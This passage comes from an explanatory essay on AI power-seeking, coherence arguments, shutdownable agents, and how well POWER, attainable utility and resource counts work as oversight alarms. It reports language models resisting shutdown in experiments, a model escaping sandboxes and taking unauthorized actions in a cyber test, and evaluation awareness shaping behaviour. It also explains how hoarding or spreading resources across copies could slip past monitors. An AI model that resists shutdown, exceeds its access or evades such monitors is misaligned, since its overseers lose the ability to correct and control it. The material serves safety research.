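An agent that cares only about drinks never loses by taking the coins, because it can still have tea every day. If it cares about the whole sequence of drinks, it almost certainly needs the coins, since without them it can get only one of the 512 sequences. If it also cares about its own actions, it is as likely to want to leave the coins as to take them. For example, it might want to press the coffee button nine times without a coin and get tea each time.

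All of these agents are coherent, so coherence alone doesn't determine whether an agent gathers coins. Real AI systems are unlikely to behave as in the bottom row, though, because designers would normally train a system to care about the drinks and not about a random record of button presses. Turner suggests that goal-directed behavior arises more naturally from coherence over resources. He adds that what counts as a resource depends on the situation. For example, money is useless to someone alone in Alpha Centauri, but time to live is still useful.

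### Any behavior maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection that doesn't require random preferences. For any policy, we can define a utility function that equals 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The policy maximizes this function, so the hermit and a robot that only twitches on the ground are both utility maximizers.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs Shah's conclusion that if any behavior fits some utility function, we learn nothing about an agent's behavior, including whether it gathers resources, from knowing that it maximizes utility. The objection applies to all agents, however far ahead they plan. But it concerns only what follows from coherence alone, so facts about an agent's training or surroundings could still justify a prediction.

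Wentworth's reply limits the claim to agents that optimize something far away. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, he argues that coherence is about whether a system maximizes utility over something specific, such as the state of the world at a much later time. He compares this to electric fields, where a suitable arrangement of charges can produce any field, but a field in empty space has to obey stricter laws. Similarly, when only a distant outcome counts, the choices leading to it have to be consistent with each other.

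Whether a policy is optimal can depend on how the outcome is described, as an example from the comments shows. An agent can enter a building by the front or side door, and from either door it can reach prize room A or B. Its policy is to go to A from the front door and to B from the side door. If only the final room matters, this policy is optimal only when the rooms are equally good. But if the final state also includes which door the agent used, "room A by the front door" and "room B by the side door" can each be the best outcome available from that door. The policy can then be optimal even if the agent isn't indifferent between the two outcomes. Wentworth agreed with this analysis.

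He therefore answers Shah for agents that mainly care about distant outcomes, but he doesn't show that AI systems will be like this. An agent might want a full warehouse next year and also want never to steal. To conclude that long-term planners gather resources, one must also assume that resources affect distant outcomes, as they do in strategy games, and that the agent needs more than it has.

Grace instead replies that coherence can make some behaviors more likely without ruling any out. An observer can always find a utility function that fits what an agent does, but the agent may still have conflicting preferences. Grace imagines two couples in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying a chat, while the second is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second is more likely to drive off once its couple settles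 the argument.

Grace's main example is Assistant-Bot, which buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week and can't attend the classes. If Assistant-Bot prefers its user to have more money, it has a reason to correct this. Its makers may also have a reason to do so, and a less wasteful competitor may replace Assistant-Bot.

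Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent with roughly the goals it started with, but less conflict between them. For example, an agent that was indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen might settle on twelve. It would be much less likely to end up wanting a particular series of twitches. Wasting less would also make the agent more effective at pursuing its goals, so Grace thinks the pressure toward coherence is probably also a pressure toward goal-directed behavior.

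The strength of this pressure is unknown, and Grace points out that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions under which an agent would correct itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, and the likely losses must be large enough to make this a priority. It must also respond to the losses by becoming more coherent, instead of deciding that losing money is good. The pressure doesn't apply to systems that have no preferences their own choices could frustrate.

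Grace's argument gives more reason to expect thrift than accumulation. Correcting Assistant-Bot's mistake would save its user at least $1 a week, but the bot would have a reason to seek more money only if its goals required more and the money was worth what the bot would give up to get it.

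## Which dangerous behaviors each measure detects

An overseer can use any of the three measures as an alarm by comparing an agent's score after an action with the score it would have had without that action. A good alarm goes off for dangerous behavior but not for harmless behavior. With attainable utility, the overseer also has to choose which goals to watch, because the agent's own goal may be unknown.

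### Resisting shutdown

An agent that shuts down has only one future left, while an agent that stays on usually has many. POWER therefore detects resistance to shutdown, as long as the description of the environment doesn't split shutdown into many states. Attainable utility also detects it, for any goal that needs the agent to keep running. Resource holdings tend to fall rather than rise when an agent resists, since resisting takes time, energy or money.

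But an agent may have more POWER while it is running and still make no effort to keep running. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents not to care when they are shut down. A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown, and its length is the time until then. Thornley's agents prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, but have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. By his definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

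Agents are rarely certain when they will be shut down, so each option can usually lead to trajectories of several lengths, each with its own probability. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, his agents are *neutral*, meaning that they never give up anything to make one length more likely than another. He illustrates the main condition with an ice cream shop that picks each customer's flavor by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavors won't bribe the server to bias the wheel.

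In another of his examples, an agent's only goal is to make paperclips, and people want to shut it down. Resisting makes a late shutdown more likely, but the agent gives up one paperclip to do so.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that shutdown comes late | 10% | 90% |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

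An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. It allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip at both lengths.

A neutral agent can still gather resources. Suppose it can add $1 to its user's account now, or invest and add $3 at the next step, with a 1% chance that shutdown comes first. Investing is worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late, so neutrality alone doesn't settle the choice. Thornley derives a stronger rule, under which the agent chooses option X over option Y whenever

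$$\sum_{l}u_l(X_l)>\sum_{l}u_l(Y_l)$$

Here X_l is what option X leads to if the trajectory has length l, and u_l is the agent's utility function for trajectories of that length. The rule doesn't depend on how likely each length is. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. Thornley compares its behavior to that of people who are certain that they can't affect when they will die. They would still save for the future, but they wouldn't try to live longer. A growing bank balance is therefore not a sign that this agent would resist shutdown.

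Whether such an agent is also safe from exploitation is less clear, because neutrality conflicts with the independence axiom. Adapting one of Thornley's examples, suppose the agent can choose between two plans:

| | Chance of a late shutdown | Earnings if early | Earnings if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 20% | $1 | $6 |
| Plan Y | 80% | $1 | $5 |

The agent prefers X, which ties with Y if shutdown comes early and earns more if it comes late. Suppose a coin toss comes first. On heads the agent follows its plan, and on tails it earns $1 and is certain to last until the late shutdown. Before the toss, its average earnings given a late shutdown are about $1.83 with X and $2.78 with Y, so it prefers Y. A trader could charge it a little to switch from X to Y before the toss, and a little more to switch back after heads. An agent that stuck to its plan would refuse the second trade. Thornley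 also considers the worry that an agent might change its own preferences to avoid such losses. He expects this to be difficult and to take a lot of resources, and thinks people would easily notice the methods that take the fewest.

Neutral agents can also be dangerous in a way that POWER would not detect. In another example, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2. Shutdown is unlikely if it earns the money legally and likely if it steals, and if it keeps running it will earn another $100. Stealing gets it $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent steals, although this cuts its expected total from $100 to $3. The theft lowers the agent's POWER because shutdown becomes likely, while a count of its money shows the extra dollar at once. Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down and retrain it.

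POWER also gives false alarms. A trash-collecting robot preserves its POWER by waiting for a gap in the traffic, as it would by resisting shutdown. Thornley's agents can take this kind of care because he defines a trajectory's length by when the shutdown signal arrives, and a car accident does not count as that signal. He also describes an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because the site is convenient. Its POWER would rise just as it would if the agent had meant to block the button. This alarm would be useful, since people could no longer reach the button, but it would not distinguish intentional from accidental blocking.

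Tests on language models show how much behavior can change while the options stay the same. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three older models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions asked them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. None of these instructions changed what the models could do, so POWER would have been about the same in every version.

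Thorstad explains the difference with the example of a dog that would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. A request can change what an agent wants to do because it is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and because it matters in itself to an agent that cares about people's wishes. This seems right, but it assumes that the agent cares about avoiding harm or about people's wishes.

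*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tests Thornley's proposal on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained the models to choose at random between short and long trajectories and to do as well as possible within each length. They then gave the models 500 prompts of a new kind, in which a model could make a late shutdown more likely by accepting lower scores. In one prompt, a model drafting a mayor's speech expects a score of 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, with a 40% chance of a late shutdown. It can raise that chance to 70% by lowering both scores by one. This would increase its expected score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would refuse.

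| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

A fully neutral model would never pay, so the training only partly worked. It did generalize to a kind of choice that was absent from the training.

Thorstad objects that this kind of training makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent has two steps to collect coins and can press a button for three more. An agent trained to choose at random between trajectory lengths presses the button only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. He compares this to arguing that nobody should pay taxes, because people are better off not having paid whether or not they go to jail. That argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley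 replies to a similar comparison that such reasoning fails only for someone who prefers one of the outcomes, and his agents have no preference between long and short trajectories. This shows that the agent isn't irrational, but the user still ends up with fewer coins.

### Hoarding

Counting resources is the obvious way to detect hoarding, and POWER is poor at it. If each coin opens one more end state, as in the earlier row of end states with entry fees, 98 coins give a POWER of 0.99 and 9,998 coins give 0.9999. Gathering the extra 9,900 coins would therefore raise an agent's POWER by less than 0.01. If the coins were already within reach of a perfectly patient agent and nobody else would take them, gathering them wouldn't raise its POWER at all, because POWER already includes whatever the agent could do with them.

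Attainable utility rises only when an agent's hoard of money makes a new goal affordable. If the goal is to buy a sandwich, a second million dollars adds nothing. An overseer would also have to track expensive goals, such as buying every power station in a region, and for those the measure might not rise until the agent could afford the last station.

Counting an agent's resources can miss hoarding. An agent can turn money into computer chips or electricity contracts, so that its bank balance falls while its hoard grows. The hoard could also be spread across a thousand copies of the agent, each holding a modest sum. The count also gives false alarms, such as when a hospital system stocks up on vaccines before winter or an agent invests on behalf of its user. In Thornley's investment example, the money goes into the user's account, and it also counts toward the agent's holdings only if the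 agent could spend it on something else.

### Gaining access or information

Information, such as the code to a safe, can raise an agent's attainable utility while its holdings stay the same. The agent's POWER may not change either, because an optimal policy in a fully observed environment enters the right code whether or not the agent has read it. To detect what the agent has learned, an overseer needs to calculate attainable utility from the agent's beliefs, or use the version of POWER based on policies the agent would actually follow.

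None of the measures accounts for permission. An agent's attainable utility can rise by the same amount whether an administrator gives it a password or it steals one. An alarm based on attainable utility would therefore go off at every authorized login to an important system.

Developers usually count unauthorized actions instead of calculating these measures. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 model less likely to escape its sandbox, an isolated testing environment, in controlled tests.

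Some of this good behavior may depend on the model recognizing a test. In a separate set of audits, Anthropic examined the model's internal states. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. In a LessWrong post that cites these audits, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

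Rates of unauthorized action also depend heavily on what the tests allow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a UK AI Security Institute test in which the earlier Mythos 5 had internet access and no cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%, it took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, not including the UK test, that found only four incidents of unauthorized access to outside systems. In most of those transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity for such an incident, so the low rate is weak evidence about what models do when they have one.

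These counts weight all unauthorized access equally, so a credential that opens an empty folder counts as much as one that opens a whole company's network. Attainable utility would distinguish the two because it measures how much the agent could do after gaining access. It complements the counts, which record whether the agent crossed a boundary.

An overseer who averages attainable utility over many goals can still miss a gain in one of them. Suppose an agent taking a test breaks into another computer to learn how the test is scored. That information is useful mainly for getting a high score. If it raises the attainable utility of that goal by 0.5 and leaves 99 others unchanged, the average rises by only 0.005, even though the gain may matter a great deal to the agent.

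*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates from transcripts how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Its measure, effective empowerment, averages this influence over the situations the agent meets while following its own policy. The paper proposes it as a proxy for capability, because agents with more influence can expect more reward if rewards are uniformly distributed. The measure can also score particular actions, which might help an overseer find when an agent gained influence. But because it is based on what an agent does, it may underrate an agent that is holding back. For example, an agent that has an administrator's password but has never used it would score much like an agent without the password.

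### Irreversible damage

An agent that permanently destroys something can no longer bring about any outcome that includes it. Irreversible damage can therefore lower the agent's POWER, and an alarm triggered only by increases in POWER would not detect it.

The loss may be very small, though. Suppose a perfectly patient agent is reorganizing an archive. It can leave the archive in any of 50 arrangements, and in each one it can keep or burn the only copy of a manuscript. With independent uniform rewards, its POWER is 100/101, or about 0.990. If it burns the manuscript, 50 outcomes remain and its POWER is 50/51, or about 0.980. If only one arrangement were possible, burning the manuscript would lower the agent's POWER from 2/3 to 1/2. The more options an agent has, the less its POWER falls when it loses half of them.

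Attainable utility is much more sensitive if the overseer watches the right goal. The attainable utility of reading the manuscript falls from 1 to 0, while that of dusting the shelves doesn't change. A penalty on changes in the attainable utility of auxiliary goals likewise depends on which goals the designers choose.

Resource holdings can rise even when an agent causes damage. An agent that cuts down an old forest has more timber to sell, and its accounts don't include the loss of the forest unless someone has counted the standing trees as a resource. Resource holdings are better at detecting damage to things with a market price, such as a warehouse that burns down.

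False alarms are common because people often want irreversible changes. A company may delete a customer's records at the customer's request, and a laboratory may destroy its last samples of a dangerous virus. Both actions permanently rule out some outcomes. POWER and attainable utility reflect the lost options but not whether they were worth keeping.

### Taking power from people

Researchers worry most about agents gaining power over people, but the basic measures describe only one agent. According to Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, goals that conflict with ours tend to lead to catastrophe because they give agents a reason to seek power. The conjecture implies that an agent with a mistaken goal would be much less dangerous if it had no reason to gain power. But avoiding shutdown doesn't always require much power over others. Thorstad observes that shutdown avoidance would support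 predictions of catastrophe if agents saw completely disempowering humanity as the only way to prevent shutdown.

To study the conjecture, researchers first had to define POWER for several agents at once. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, considers games in which each player learns its own goal and all the players then act at the same time. A strategy profile, written σ, states what every player would do for each goal it might have. A player's POWER is the most it could expect to get, on average over its goals, if everyone else followed the profile:

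$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{R_i}\Big[\max_{a_i}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(a_i,a_{-i})\mid R_i,\sigma_{-i}\big]\Big]$$

R_i and a_i are player i's reward function and action, a_{−i} stands for the other players' actions, and σ_{−i} is the part of the profile that determines them.

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so one player can gain only if others lose. Stavrianos proves that in such a game

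$$\sum_i\text{POWER}_i(\sigma)\ \ge\ c$$

Each player's POWER is at least the reward it expects from following the profile, because following the profile is one of its options. Those expected rewards add up to c, so the players' total POWER is at least c. The total equals c exactly when no player could do better by changing only its own strategy, which is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose one child hides on the left or the right, and another child looks in one of the two places. The seeker gets 1 point for finding the hider, and otherwise the hider gets the point.

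| Hider | Seeker | Hider's POWER | Seeker's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always left | always looks right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| always left | looks at random | ½ | 1 | 1½ |
| hides at random | looks at random | ½ | ½ | 1 |

When the seeker starts searching at random, its own POWER stays at 1 and the hider's falls by half. Stavrianos concludes that, in general, playing better doesn't change a player's own POWER but can lower its opponents' POWER. An overseer who watched only an AI system's POWER could therefore miss that people were losing the ability to resist it. But a fall in people's POWER may mean only that the system has stopped making mistakes they could exploit.

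One reader found the theorem obvious, but Turner had at first expected the total to be constant whatever the players did. The definition leaves out some kinds of power because it holds the other players' strategies fixed. Turner's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, and the definition does not cover this advantage. Turner has since added a warning about treating reward functions as goals to his own copy of the post, as he did with his earlier work.

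### The Harris and Suo experiments

Most goals are neither identical nor directly opposed. Harris and simonsdsuo (Simon Suo's username) tested the cases in between in *Instrumental convergence* (2022) and related posts. Their simplest world is a three-by-three grid with two agents, representing a human and an AI. Each agent can be on any square, so there are 81 possible arrangements. Every reward function assigns each arrangement a random reward between 0 and 1.

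The human first learned the best policy for each of its possible reward functions while the AI moved at random. The AI then learned the best response to each of those policies, which stayed fixed. This setup represents an AI that learns far faster than people. Harris and Suo then calculated both agents' POWER in every arrangement, averaging over pairs of reward functions, and checked whether arrangements that were good for one agent were also good for the other.

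| How the goals are related | Correlation between the rewards | Correlation between the two agents' POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 |
| Partly shared | about 0.2 | about 0 |
| Independent | 0 | about −0.5 |

When the goals were identical, the human had slightly more POWER with the AI in the center and the human in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914). The AI was the better player, so the human benefited from the AI's freedom to move. When the goals were independent, the human had the most POWER when it was in the center and the AI was in a corner. Harris concludes that agents whose final goals don't compete still tend to compete over the positions that help them achieve those goals.

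The agents in these experiments could not push or block each other, and could stand on the same square. They still competed because each arrangement of the two agents had its own random reward, so the human cared about the AI's position as well as its own. If the human's rewards had depended only on its own square, the AI could not have lowered the human's POWER. The experiments are therefore good evidence about agents with preferences over the whole shared world, but weaker evidence about agents that care mostly about their own situation. The 0.2 threshold also depends on how Harris and Suo mixed identical and independent goals, and could change with another method. A later post in the series covers larger worlds in which the agents interact physically.

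### Fixed stocks and shared growth

Whether an AI system's gains come at people's expense depends partly on whether total resources can grow. Suppose a person and an AI system each have their own row of end states, and each coin lets its holder reach one more. Each starts with five coins. In one case, the AI takes four of the person's coins. In the other, it finds ten new coins, keeps nine and gives the person one.

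| | AI's coins | Person's coins | AI's POWER | Person's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The AI takes four coins | 9 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| The AI finds ten coins | 14 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The AI's coins and POWER rise more in the harmless case than in the harmful one, so neither can measure harm to the person. The theft raises the AI's POWER by only 0.05 but lowers the person's by 0.19. The total number of coins stays the same, but total POWER falls because an agent that already has many options gains little from a few more.

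The person's share of the coins falls in both cases, from 50% to 10% after the theft and to 30% after the discovery. A falling share is harmless here only because the two rows are separate. If the AI and the person had to bid for the same end states, the AI could outbid the person for most of them with its 14 coins.

Stavrianos suspects that when all players have the same rewards, their total POWER is as high as it would be if everyone else did what each player wanted. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats games with identical rewards and constant-sum games as the two extremes of a general relation between how much players' goals agree and how scarce POWER is.

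### Measuring people's power directly

Since the harm falls on people, a more direct approach is to measure what they can do. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, does this by estimating a person's chance of achieving each of many possible goals. A goal here is an event that the person might want to bring about, and the person's power in state s is

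$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

V_h(s, g) is the probability that person h achieves goal g if they try, given what the AI system and other people will do. The logarithm expresses power in bits, so each doubling of the sum adds one bit. The exponent ζ is above 1, which makes reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, as the paper suggests, and each possible outcome as a separate goal, the measure gives these values:

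| What the person can do | Sum | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choose any of four outcomes for certain | 4 | 2 |
| Choose either of two outcomes for certain | 2 | 1 |
| Choose between two coin tosses with four different results | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing, while chance picks one of four outcomes | ¼ | −2 |

POWER is calculated for an agent that acts optimally, whereas Heitzig and Potham allow for habits, mistakes and limited knowledge. They also model the person as assuming that the AI might take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. An AI can therefore raise the person's measured power by labeling its buttons properly or by making promises about how it will respond to commands. The measure should also fall when an AI conceals what a button does, even though the person's resources haven't changed.

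The formula for combining people's power gives extra weight to those who have little. Suppose two towns each have two residents and four bits of power in total. In the first town each resident has two bits, and in the second one resident has all four. The simplest version of the formula adds up 1/2^W over a town's residents, where W is a person's power in bits, and a larger sum means the town is worse off. The sum is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5 in the equal town and 1/16 + 1 ≈ 1.06 in the unequal one, so the equal town ranks higher. A system that gave one person enormous power by taking away another's last options would therefore count as doing harm.

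This measure comes closest to tracking what people fear losing, and the system doesn't have to infer what anyone actually wants. But it needs a good model of the world, estimates of how well people make decisions, and a list of possible goals. If the AI system supplies all of these, a mistake in its model could cause both the system and its overseers to miss a real loss of human power.

### The five behaviors compared

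The table shows the typical reading for each behavior, compared with what would have happened without it. It assumes a patient agent and POWER averaged over many different goals.

| Behavior | Agent's resource holdings | Agent's POWER | Attainable utility | Harmless behavior with a similar reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | usually lower, because resisting has a cost | higher | higher for goals that need the agent running | waiting for a gap in traffic |
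| Hoarding | higher, if the overseer counts the right resources and every account | barely higher once the agent has many options | higher only for goals the agent couldn't afford before | investing for a user |
| Gaining access or information | unchanged | may be unchanged, because POWER assumes perfect play | higher for goals that use what the agent gained | an authorized login |
| Irreversible damage | higher or lower | lower, but only slightly if many options remain | lower for goals that need what the agent destroyed | deleting records at their owner's request |
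| Taking power from people | higher if the agent takes their resources | slightly higher or unchanged, while people's own POWER falls | lower for people's goals, whatever happens to the agent's | learning to play a game better |
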